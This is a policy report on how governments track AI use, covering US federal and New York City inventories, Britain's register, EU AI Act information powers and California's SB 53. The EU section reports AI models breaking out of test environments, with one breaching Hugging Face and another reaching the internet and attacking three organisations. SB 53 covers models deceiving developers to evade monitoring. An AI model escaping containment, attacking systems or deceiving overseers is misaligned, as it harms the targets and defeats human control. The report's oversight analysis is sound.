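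Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, photographs travellers at airports and uses face recognition to compare the pictures with photographs the government already holds, such as those from passports. The department's AI inventory left this system out, even though it was used openly.

None of the usual reasons for withholding a use fits this case well. The system was in operation, so it was not research. Its existence was public knowledge and its cameras were in full view at the airport, so it was hard to call sensitive, and concealing it would have made little sense. It is also unlikely to have been in a confidential part of the inventory, because Homeland Security marked all 21 of the uses in GAO's 2022 figures as releasable. Somebody probably forgot the system or thought another office would report it. The department did list other entries that it later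 decided were not AI.

Outsiders could find the omission by comparing what the agency reported about itself with a source produced for another purpose, in this case the public record of the airport programme. Contracts, privacy assessments, court filings and lists that agencies must keep under other laws could also be used. The comparison doesn't require access to the agency's files, so a journalist can do it as well as an auditor.

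Comparing an inventory with outside sources can reveal only those missing systems that have left a trace elsewhere, and the ones that nobody outside government has heard of are likely to be the ones people most need to find. The comparison also gives no estimate of how many systems are missing, because finding one omission shows only that the inventory is incomplete.

The same method works for agencies that report nothing. The Stanford researchers used it to reject the housing department's statement that it had no relevant uses. GAO recorded a similar answer from that department and from the Small Business Administration, and both were on the researchers' list of agencies with known AI. An auditor with that list could have asked both agencies specifically about their known AI.

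### The state comptroller's audits of New York City

The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, also audited New York City's algorithm reporting. His office is separate from that of the city comptroller, who had put questions to the task force in 2019. DiNapoli's first audit, published in 2023, examined how a sample of agencies governed their use of AI from January 2019 to November 2022, including the police, education and buildings departments and the Administration for Children's Services. He found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches", according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

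According to Smart Cities Dive, the audit recommended that the city adopt a unified framework for AI, identify gaps in its policies, and put policies in place to govern AI effectively. A follow-up report of 27 August 2026 found that the Office of Technology & Innovation had "partially implemented" all three recommendations. The city had written definitions of AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing the risks of individual tools. It had not yet set requirements for approving tools or procedures for checking their data quality and monitoring their accuracy and bias.

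DiNapoli told City & State that the city still had no full list of the AI tools its agencies use. The auditors were also concerned that the city relied on agencies to report their own tools, and that some risk assessments were consultative or voluntary. The Office of Technology & Innovation replied that it was reviewing the findings, and pointed to the record number of tools in its March report.

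Local Law 35 requires agencies to report only tools that materially affect the public, so even a perfect report would not be a complete inventory of the city's AI. An agency might also leave out a tool that does meet the law's test. A wider law would cover more tools, but finding wrongly omitted ones needs someone outside the agency to look, and the city has been slow to appoint anyone. In 2025 the Council passed laws requiring a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and create a process for public complaints. The office was due by June 2026. City Hall said that summer that the budget included six positions for it, but the city had announced nothing further about the office's work when City & State reported on the audit.

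The state government has had similar trouble with its own agencies. In its first attempt to track its use of AI, only 13 of roughly 100 agencies publicly reported a use that could directly affect the public, according to *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, July 2026). That is a lower share than the city's 19 of 58, although the state and city rules differ.

### Comparing two police lists

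New York City has a second list that allows a comparison like the one with the airport cameras. The Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the New York City Police Department (NYPD) to publish a policy for each surveillance technology it uses, describing what the technology can do, the rules for using it and how long the department keeps the data. The NYPD listed 41 technologies in 2026. One of them, for intercepting transactions, is new and may not have been in use in 2025, which leaves 40 to compare with the three tools in the 2025 algorithm report.

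The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation identifies those three as face recognition; Patternizr, which looks for crimes that may belong to the same pattern; and ShotSpotter, which detects possible gunfire by sound.

| Technology | POST Act list | 2025 algorithm report | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Yes | Yes | No difference |
| ShotSpotter | Yes | Yes | No difference |
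| Patternizr | Not by name | Yes | May fall under "data analysis tools" |
| Cameras, recorders, aircraft, robots | Yes | No | Different definitions |
| Domain Awareness System | Yes | No | Different definitions |
| Licence-plate readers | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Other data analysis tools | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Iris recognition | Yes | No | Looks like an omission |
| Social network analysis tools | Yes | No | Looks like an omission |

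Most of the gap between 40 and three comes from the two laws' different definitions. The POST Act covers equipment that collects information, such as body-worn cameras, drones and tracking devices. Local Law 35 covers tools that analyse data and help someone make a decision, so a camera that only records belongs on the POST Act list but not the Local Law 35 list.

The Domain Awareness System is a less obvious case. It lets officers search 911 calls, arrest records, plate-reader data and ShotSpotter alerts in one place, and shows vehicles, addresses and people that may be connected with a person. But NYPD's *Domain Awareness System* (2026) describes it as a central store that cannot read plates or detect gunfire, and says it uses no video analytics. By that description, it retrieves what other tools have produced, so the department could fairly leave it out of the algorithm report.

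Licence-plate readers are harder to classify. A processor turns the picture of a plate into text, and according to NYPD's *License Plate Reader (LPR) Surveillance Technology* (2026), police may create alerts for a complete or partial number. If an alert leads officers to stop a car, the reader has arguably assisted a decision that affects the driver, unless matching plate numbers is too simple to count as data analysis.

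The case for calling iris recognition an omission is stronger. Since 2010 the department has photographed the irises of people it arrests, with their consent, when they enter central booking. It takes a second image just before they go before a judge. According to NYPD's *Iris Recognition* (2026), software compares the two images and reports a match, a mismatch or an error. The algorithm report classes face recognition as a "matching" tool, and iris recognition likewise matches images of a body part and reports the result to an officer.

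The department has some arguments for leaving its iris recognition software out of the inventory. The software only confirms that a person is who the records show, whereas face recognition searches for an unknown suspect among many photographs. Staff can also check an arrest photograph if the scanner keeps failing, so the effect on most people is small. But someone whose scan comes back as a mismatch could be taken for an impostor, which would plainly affect that person's interests. The department adopted the software after at least six people had posed as other arrestees to face a lesser charge.

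The social network analysis tools are the clearest omission. The department uses products from ShadowDragon and Voyager Labs to process information from social media. NYPD's *Social Network Analysis Tools* (2026) gives the example of an assault by several people, in which the tools can reveal leads by "highlighting otherwise unknown connections" between them. Such connections help detectives decide whom to investigate. The department stresses that the results alone do not justify an arrest, but it also requires trained staff to review face recognition matches, and it reported that tool. It could best defend the omission by arguing that these products only gather and sort public posts, without using any method that Local Law 35 covers. Outsiders can't check that claim because the policy doesn't explain how the software finds a connection.

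The department has avoided saying whether these tools use AI. The draft iris, social network, data analysis and Domain Awareness policies said the technologies did not use AI or machine learning. After the public comment period in early 2021, the department removed the statements, explaining that commenters had pointed to a lack of standard definitions. It did the same in NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), even though face recognition is one of the three tools it reports as algorithmic. Removing the doubtful statements was better than keeping them, but the department did not replace them. If it could not decide whether a tool used AI, it is unclear how it applied Local Law 35's data-analysis test.

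This comparison is weaker than the one with the airport cameras because the police wrote both lists. It can reveal inconsistencies between them, but not a system missing from both. The department's grouping of technologies adds to the problem. The POST Act requires the police department's inspector general to audit the department's compliance every year, and the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report* (2022) announced the first of these audits. Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance, biometrics it deploys* reports that the inspector general found the department had largely complied, but that its approach could let it deploy a new robot without informing City Hall. The department has since revised its policies to comply with a 2025 amendment to the Act, and now lists three kinds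 of robot separately instead of grouping them with "situational awareness cameras".

NYPD's *Data Analysis Tools* (2026), a POST Act policy, still covers these tools as a group. It names products from two suppliers, Domino Data Labs and IBM, and says the department has withheld others because disclosing them would interfere with active investigations. Local Law 35 contains nearly the same exemption, so the department may have kept the same tools out of the algorithm report. The POST Act policy discloses the omission and the reason for it, while the police entry in the algorithm report lists three tools without mentioning any omissions.

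## What made agencies report more, and what the higher counts show

Despite these omissions, the inventories have grown quickly. Federal agencies listed about 700 uses of AI for 2023 and 3,611 for 2025, and New York City's list grew from 31 tools for 2022 to 86 for 2025. Agencies were certainly using more AI by 2025. But they also faced more pressure to report it, and the rules on what to report had changed, so the totals alone can't show how much of the increase comes from new use.

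### The Advancing American AI Act

Congress made the federal inventories a legal requirement in December 2022 by including the Advancing American AI Act in that year's defence bill. The Act requires OMB to make each agency prepare an inventory of its current and planned uses of AI, keep it up to date and publish it as far as practicable. The requirement lasts five years, so it will lapse in the winter of 2027–28 unless Congress renews it. Trump's 2020 order has no end date, so it would still require inventories after that, but a president could cancel it at any time.

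The statute had little visible effect at first. OMB's combined list for 2023 held roughly 700 uses, according to FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. That was fewer than the 888 that agencies had marked as releasable in the round GAO audited, perhaps because they had removed some research projects that did not belong in the inventories. Twenty-one agencies contributed in 2023, according to the Brookings Institution's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). All had at least 1,000 employees, although OMB had required small agencies to take part starting that year.

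### Chief AI officers and compliance plans

The bigger change came in March 2024, when OMB issued a memorandum to carry out Biden's October 2023 order on AI. Each agency had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer. By September it had to publish either a plan for complying with the memorandum or a written statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to. The next inventory, due in December, had to identify any use that could affect people's rights or safety, and the agency had to apply minimum safeguards to those uses or stop them. OMB also told agencies to post their inventories at a consistent web address, and it put the combined data on GitHub, so outsiders no longer had to search agency websites for the inventories, as the Stanford researchers had in 2022.

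Another Stanford team, again including Ho, checked the results at 266 agencies, using information that was public on 20 October 2024. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* that 80 agencies (30%) had publicly named a chief AI officer, including 33 of the 35 largest. Of the 80 officers, 89% already had another significant job, such as chief information officer, and only one came from outside government. Wang and colleagues doubt that people with two jobs can give AI enough attention. This may matter less for an inventory than for other duties, because a chief information officer ought to know what software the agency runs.

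Thirty of the 35 large agencies (86%) had published a plan or a statement that they did not use AI. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the 12% of agencies that published plans under the 2019 order. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the 12% came from a list that included small regulators and White House offices. Across all 266 agencies, 55 (21%) had published something. Still, all 24 main departments and agencies published a plan, 19 of them by the deadline. The 24 include the Treasury, which had published no inventory in 2022.

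Only 42 of the 55 published plans, so the other 13 presumably filed nil returns, which hardly any agency had done in 2022.

An agency could publish a plan without revealing much. *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* (Tobin-Miyaji, 2024) reviewed 31 plans for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had lobbied for strict reporting rules, and found most of them vague. When the template asked about barriers to responsible use, the Securities and Exchange Commission answered that it planned to set up a working group to identify them. The Department of Energy largely repeated the memorandum's own requirements. Wang and colleagues, who found more of the plans and were less critical, also found that 25 of the 42 agencies were developing rules for generative AI but only nine explained how their safeguards would work.

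Almost none of the plans Tobin-Miyaji read mentioned a particular use of AI. The Social Security Administration's plan did not mention Insight, a tool the agency uses to alert staff to possible problems in disability decisions. The agency's inspector general had already surveyed staff who used Insight, and a fifth of them reported problems with the accuracy of its alerts.

The inventories were often no more helpful. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed an app that runs in the background of veterans' phones and records how often and for how long they use other apps. The entry didn't mention that the app compares these habits with those of people who have conditions such as depression, which the department had announced in a 2021 news release. The 2024 memorandum made agencies much more likely to answer, but it did less to make their answers informative.

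Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That April, OMB replaced the memorandum with one that kept the chief AI officers, the inventories and most of the safeguards, but used a single "high-impact" category instead of the rights and safety categories.

### Two different totals for 2024

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* says reported AI uses rose 105% from 2024 to 2025, whereas Brookings says they rose 69%. They agree on the 2025 total but use different totals for 2024. Government Executive's is 1,757. Brookings' percentage implies about 2,133, the number FedScoop says the 2024 inventory "ultimately" included. The smaller number seems to be an early count from December 2024, before some agencies had filed. The 69% is therefore the better figure, because the 105% counts 2024 uses that agencies reported late as if they were new in 2025.

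Government Executive reports that 56 agencies submitted inventories in 2025, while Brookings reports that 41 agencies documented uses. The other 15 may have reported no uses, though neither outlet explains the difference.

| Inventory | Uses made public | Agencies listing uses | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 888 marked releasable | Up to 20 of the 23 GAO studied | First round under the 2020 order |
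| 2023 | About 700 | 21 | Duty now in statute |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 41 | Chief AI officers, minimum safeguards, consistent web address |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 | "High-impact" category |

In 2024 the number of agencies listing uses nearly doubled and the total number of uses tripled. In 2025 the total rose again, but the number of agencies stayed at 41. Nine of them were reporting for the first time, so about nine others must have dropped out. One may have been the Agency for International Development, which the administration closed that year. Brookings' figures imply that the 13 largest agencies accounted for about 86% of the 2025 increase. Their average rose from 114 uses in 2024 to 211 in 2025.

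Much of the 2024 increase therefore probably came from agencies disclosing uses they already had, since twice as many agencies were reporting and OMB had just improved its instructions. In 2025 the same large agencies were answering broadly similar questions, so more of that year's increase is likely to be new use. Disclosure and new use can't be separated exactly. Brookings attributes some of the growth in both years to clearer guidance, and it had trouble tracking individual uses because OMB's combined data for earlier years left out the identifiers that some agencies had assigned.

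The number of entries is a poor measure of how much AI the government uses. Microsoft's Copilot assistant appears in 102 entries, and each counts once whether it covers a few analysts or a whole department. Of the uses for which agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60% were still in pilot or earlier. Twenty-five entries mention Anthropic's Claude, and the administration later ordered agencies to stop using that company's software, so some of the list was probably out of date within months. According to Brookings, the total also leaves out anything deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that Trump launched in 2025.

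### High-impact uses and the April 2026 deadline

Agencies marked 445 uses as high-impact in 2025 (12.3% of the total), compared with 351 marked as affecting rights or safety in 2024 (16.5%). Brookings points to a change of wording, from AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome to AI that is "the principal basis" for one. But Tobin-Miyaji's summary shows that the 2024 definition also used the phrase "principal basis". The "significantly influence" wording seems to come from the 2024 memorandum's list of uses that agencies had to presume were risky. If so, the basic test barely changed, and agencies mainly gained more room to argue that a particular use did not meet it.

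Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses in the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of those marked as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 were marked high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Eight uses without the 2024 label were marked high-impact in 2025. Nine of the 32 were law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the 32 included software that sorts threats for FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. This may be true of the FBI software if an agent also reads every report. But the agency makes that judgement itself, and a high-impact label brings extra work.

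Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about testing, monitoring and appeals. When a testing field is blank, readers can't tell whether the agency ran the test.

OMB had given agencies until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very uneven results:

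- The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short. It reported one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.
- Veterans Affairs, which has 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, completed all nine compliance fields for the 90 in operation. It moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them.
- The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy decided that three uses were not high-impact after all. Two of these were Copilot products at a national laboratory.
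- NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that an independent review was incomplete and the monitoring plan unfinished.
- The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no update and did not reply.

The Veterans Affairs entries do not fit Brookings' figure, because 90 complete entries would be at least 20% of all high-impact uses in operation, and the share with gaps could not then be above 85%. Brookings probably used data from before the department's update, or found some of the department's answers inadequate. Either way, the deadline appears to have led the agency with the most to report to disclose a good deal of information.

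The reclassified uses are harder to judge. An ordinary office assistant at a laboratory probably should not have been on the high-impact list, so Energy may have corrected a mistake. But an agency could also change a label to avoid the safeguards, and the inventory would look the same in both cases.

Homeland Security's missing update matters most for the public because the department's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that law-enforcement agents use to photograph a person and check the face against a database. The department had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, which may explain the missing update, though OMB had announced the deadline a year earlier. As a sanction, the memorandum required an agency to stop using the tool, but it left enforcement to the agency itself.

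### New York City's counts

New York City's agencies reported 31 tools for 2022, 46 for 2023, 55 for 2024 and 86 for 2025. The number of agencies that reported any was 11, 14, 13 and 19 in those years. The 2025 figures were still the latest when Vital City's *AI and the City* described the list in November 2026. That year, 39 of the 58 participating agencies reported no tools, and the health department and the Mayor's Office together reported a third of the total.

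Some of the latest increase comes from tools that agencies have only recently started using. City & State's selection of the tools includes seven that agencies first used in 2025, such as software that matches photographs sent to the city's 311 complaints line with the right type of request. The Office of Technology & Innovation lists another, a model that the Administration for Children's Services has used since February 2025 to score children whose families receive preventive services, about 100 days after the services begin. The model estimates whether an investigation in the next two years will find evidence of maltreatment, and senior staff use the ranking to decide which families' planning conferences get a specialist.

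This model affects families more directly than the one that selects investigations for quality review, and the public could read about it 13 months after the agency began using it. The shadow report's contributors could not confirm the earlier model after 19 months, so the annual list has clearly helped here.

Other entries suggest that agencies have begun to report tools they could have left out. Several mayoral offices listed ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails and thinking up interview questions. The youth department listed software that picks clips from its podcast. The Department of Environmental Protection listed Google's Gemini because staff had turned an image it generated into the icon for a noise app, a use that does not seem to meet Local Law 35's public-impact test.

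Listing too much does little harm, but it makes a rising total weak evidence that agencies are reporting the tools that matter. The Department of Finance, which values the city's property for tax, reported no tools, although the task force's 2019 checklist had given property valuation as an example of a decision that could count. The department's methods may fall outside Local Law 35's data-analysis test, but the list doesn't include reasons when an agency reports no tools.

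The Office of Technology & Innovation also lengthened the form for 2025, after public sessions in Queens libraries. The office asked for more detail on data and suppliers, and added questions about how often an agency uses a tool and how much autonomy the tool has. The number of reported tools still rose by 56%, so the longer form doesn't seem to have discouraged agencies from reporting.

### From the algorithms officer to the GUARD Act

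De Blasio appointed an algorithms officer after the task force reported, but the next mayor, Eric Adams, cut the post in 2022 and gave its duties to the new Office of Technology & Innovation, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI*. The yearly list continued because Local Law 35 required it. Adams published an AI Action Plan with 37 goals in 2023. His technology office later said it had "addressed" 35 of them but did not make clear which it had finished. The New York City Council complained that agencies could ignore the plan because its guidance was voluntary.

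On 25 November 2025 the Council passed three bills that it called the GUARD Act, short for Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure. The main bill, which passed 48 to 0, creates the Office of Algorithmic Accountability. According to *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), a page on the legislation tracker intro.nyc, the office will assess tools before agencies deploy them, carry out corrective action and report its results to the Council and the mayor. The second bill sets minimum standards for agencies' use of AI, and the third requires a public list of the systems the office has assessed.

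All three are now law, and intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* lists them as Local Laws 188, 193 and 195. The city budgeted $1.4 million for the office's six employees, but in July, after the deadline had passed, there was no sign that the office existed, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* City & State had found no further news of the office by the start of September.

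Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, hired Rashida Richardson, the editor of the shadow report, as a senior adviser on technology, according to City & State's *City Hall hires expert on AI and privacy* (2026). She advises the deputy mayor who oversees the city's technology office.

If the city sets up the office, its list could be better evidence than the current one, because the people who assess a system would also describe it. It would still cover only systems the office had heard about and had time to examine. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project told the Council before the vote that the bills did not spell out the standards or the criteria for audits. Six people would also have a lot to do, since agencies reported 86 tools in 2025 alone.

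### The British register

Britain first tried a voluntary system. In November 2021 the government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies use to describe a tool, the decisions it supports, the data it uses and who is responsible for it. Three years later the public register held fewer than ten records.

In February 2024, the government announced that the standard would become mandatory for central departments as a matter of policy, not statute. That November, the Guardian reported that no department had registered a tool since the announcement. The government published 14 records the next month, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 in January 2025.

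The rule change probably helped, since departments published more records in a few weeks than in the previous three years. But they did so about ten months after the announcement and soon after the press had noticed the lack of records. Officials may already have been preparing the records, so the Guardian's coverage may not explain the whole increase. Thirty-three was still a small number for all of central government, and a department with nothing on the register might have had no relevant tools or might not have written the records.

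### Which measures raised reporting

California offers the best evidence that better requests lead agencies to report more systems, because no other case separates the effect of the request from other factors so clearly. The number of high-risk systems reported there rose from zero to six after closer questioning, with no change in the law.

The federal increase in 2024 is harder to attribute, because OMB introduced chief AI officers, clearer instructions and safeguards within months of each other. The officers probably helped, since they gave OMB a specific person to contact. But the agencies that named officers were mostly large ones that OMB was already watching most closely, so that attention may have caused the increase instead.

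Statutes seem to help more with maintaining an inventory than with starting one. The federal list did not grow in the year after Congress passed the Act. But New York's yearly list continued after the mayor cut the officer's post. The federal inventories also continued after a change of president, although the 2020 order would have supported them even without the Act.

Publishing the inventories helps mainly because people read them. Brookings could find the 32 downgraded uses because OMB had released both years' data, and FedScoop could compare NASA's statement with its inventory entry. Both relied on a form with a separate field for each safeguard, since a general description of a tool would have hidden the gaps.

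The threat of having to stop using a tool seems to have improved the detail in some entries, especially at Veterans Affairs, and it led agencies to retire a few uses. It is less likely to have made agencies list more uses. Under the federal rules, an agency that reports a high-impact use must test and monitor it and meet a deadline, while an agency that omits one faces no fine and will usually escape notice.

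## What governments can require AI developers to disclose today

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the European Union's executive, has been able to fine an AI company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales for giving an incomplete answer to its questions. By contrast, a US federal agency faces no fine for leaving a system off its inventory. California relies mainly on reports that developers write themselves, and New York will do the same from January 2027. US federal officials have no law designed to make AI developers disclose information, so they use general powers or depend on the companies' cooperation.

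### Requests for documents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers companies, including American ones, that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task, and their developers must keep technical documentation. Developers of the most powerful models must also notify the European Commission when they know they are building one, assess and reduce its risks, and track and report serious incidents. Most of these developers have signed a code of practice that sets deadlines for the reports, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

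Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request this documentation and any other information it needs to decide whether a developer is complying. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline (European Commission, *Article 91*). The Act sets no standard deadline, so the Commission can allow less time for a factual question than for a large set of files. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible if the reply is wrong.

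The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million, and a company with turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's main rules, ignoring a request, refusing access to a model, or supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". It must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

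The word "incomplete" makes this power much stronger than the powers used to compile the inventories. A developer that knows of five incidents breaks the law if it accurately describes only three. A California agency that wrongly answered "no" to the state's 2025 survey risked only questions from reporters.

A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. Most of the experts are academics, and all have signed confidentiality declarations, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel can ask the Commission to request information it needs for its work from a developer. The Commission may refuse, so the panel, like New York's task force, depends on officials to pass on its questions. But the Commission's officials can compel an answer, and they don't run the systems in question.

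### Access to the models

The AI Office can also test a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate EU-wide risks, particularly after a warning from the panel. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need the board's consent. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests.

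*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access the European Commission can demand. The Commission may ask for access to the source code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), and the computers that host it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system while using it. This access can match or exceed what the developer gives its own employees. By comparison, GAO has a right of access to federal agencies' records, and New York's task force members wanted little more than basic facts about a few systems.

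The Commission may also require the developer to turn off any logging that would record what the evaluators did. A developer that could read those logs would know which tests the evaluators used and could prepare its next model for them.

When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any ownership, staff or resources that the expert shares with a developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible but may be awkward to apply, because few people have tested frontier models in depth, and many of those who have did it by arrangement with the companies.

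The AI Office may also struggle to use so much access. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Those 40 have to supervise several companies that release new models every few months.

Developers cannot withhold documents from the Commission simply by calling them trade secrets. The regulation limits what the Commission may pass on to others once it has opened formal proceedings. The Commission can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy, document by document, and supply a version that others can read. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not secret. According to the AI Now Institute, New York's suppliers could make broad claims of secrecy without such justification.

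### The first requests

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes that the office's approach had been very cooperative until then. The European Commission had announced that not much would change in August. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* called informal talks with developers "a first tool of choice" and said the Commission might use its new powers where the talks were not enough.

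Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's requests to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after its public release. She did not name the companies, and said some developers had received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them. More than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

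The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. The AI Act does not describe two stages, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with "a request". The Commission may be following EU competition law, under which a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a "simple" request but not for ignoring it. If so, a developer with something to hide would do better to ignore the first letter than to answer it dishonestly, though it would gain only a little time.

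The requests followed security incidents at AI companies that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. At a press briefing on 11 September, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he also said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

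Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This is good evidence that voluntary disclosure left out information the regulator wanted. Nobody has published the replies, so it is unclear whether the formal requests produced that information.

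The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The first question is a request for an inventory, and it has the same weakness as earlier inventories. The Commission can check the companies' count of the incidents they have found only against the cases it has heard about. The threat of a fine gives the companies a reason to count honestly, but it does little about incidents they have missed.

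On 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission can request information or test a model without opening proceedings. Opening them starts the process that can lead to a fine. The Commission must then send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In an emergency, it can order a company to keep a model off the market even before proceedings begin. It has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine, and each new request for information restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years.

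### The dispute over testing

The Commission's case may fail because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and in October lawyers questioned whether the Act applied to them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

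The lawyers' argument is strongest for an unreleased model used only in the laboratory. It is weaker if the company was testing a model it already sold, or a close relative of one, because the duty to assess the risks of a model on the market plausibly covers what the model does in tests. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act. This suggests that OpenAI's lawyers thought the Act might apply, though they may just have been cautious.

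If the exemption covers all testing, the Commission may struggle in future requests to demand information about the stage when developers first discover what a model can do. Developers could answer accurately about their released products and leave out the incidents that worry regulators most.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued before August that the office's first months of enforcement would determine whether developers took the code of practice seriously. So far the office has used only its mildest powers. Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament call for the EU to be able to verify what developers report, such as their use of computing power and test results. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations.

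### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's main law on frontier developers, was enacted on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only the largest training runs reach. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

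California's AI safety law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to review it every year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* adds that the framework must cover internal governance, the security of unreleased model weights and plans for responding to incidents. Before releasing a new model, a developer must publish a transparency report with the results of its risk assessments and a description of any third-party involvement, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A developer that used no outside testers can say so and still comply.

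Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. But they must describe what they redacted and why, as far as they can without revealing what the redactions protect, and keep the full version for five years. New York's abandoned 2017 draft would have required something similar of the city, and the shadow report recommended it again in 2019. California applied the idea to companies but gave no office the right to see the full version.

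Developers also use models internally, often before release. California's *SB 53* requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from this internal use. They must do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The office receives the developer's summary of its own assessment, without the evidence behind it.

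Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" describing it, according to the section's text on CounselStack. Members of the public can also report incidents.

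The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four situations:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, results in actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

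The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only under the last heading, if at all. Its lawyers could dispute both whether the agents had deceived the company and how much the risk had risen. California chose a high threshold partly to avoid receiving too many trivial reports, the same worry that New York's task force had about spreadsheets. As a result, the state may not be told about the near misses from which it could learn the most.

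The law also does not require developers to report that they had no incidents, so the Office of Emergency Services cannot tell a developer with no incidents from one that decided its incidents did not qualify.

SB 53 gives the state no right to demand documents. The Office of Emergency Services receives what the law requires developers to send, but it can't use the law to demand an unredacted framework or the test results behind a summary. The attorney general, who enforces the law, can subpoena documents under a general investigative power that predates SB 53, but someone must first suspect a violation.

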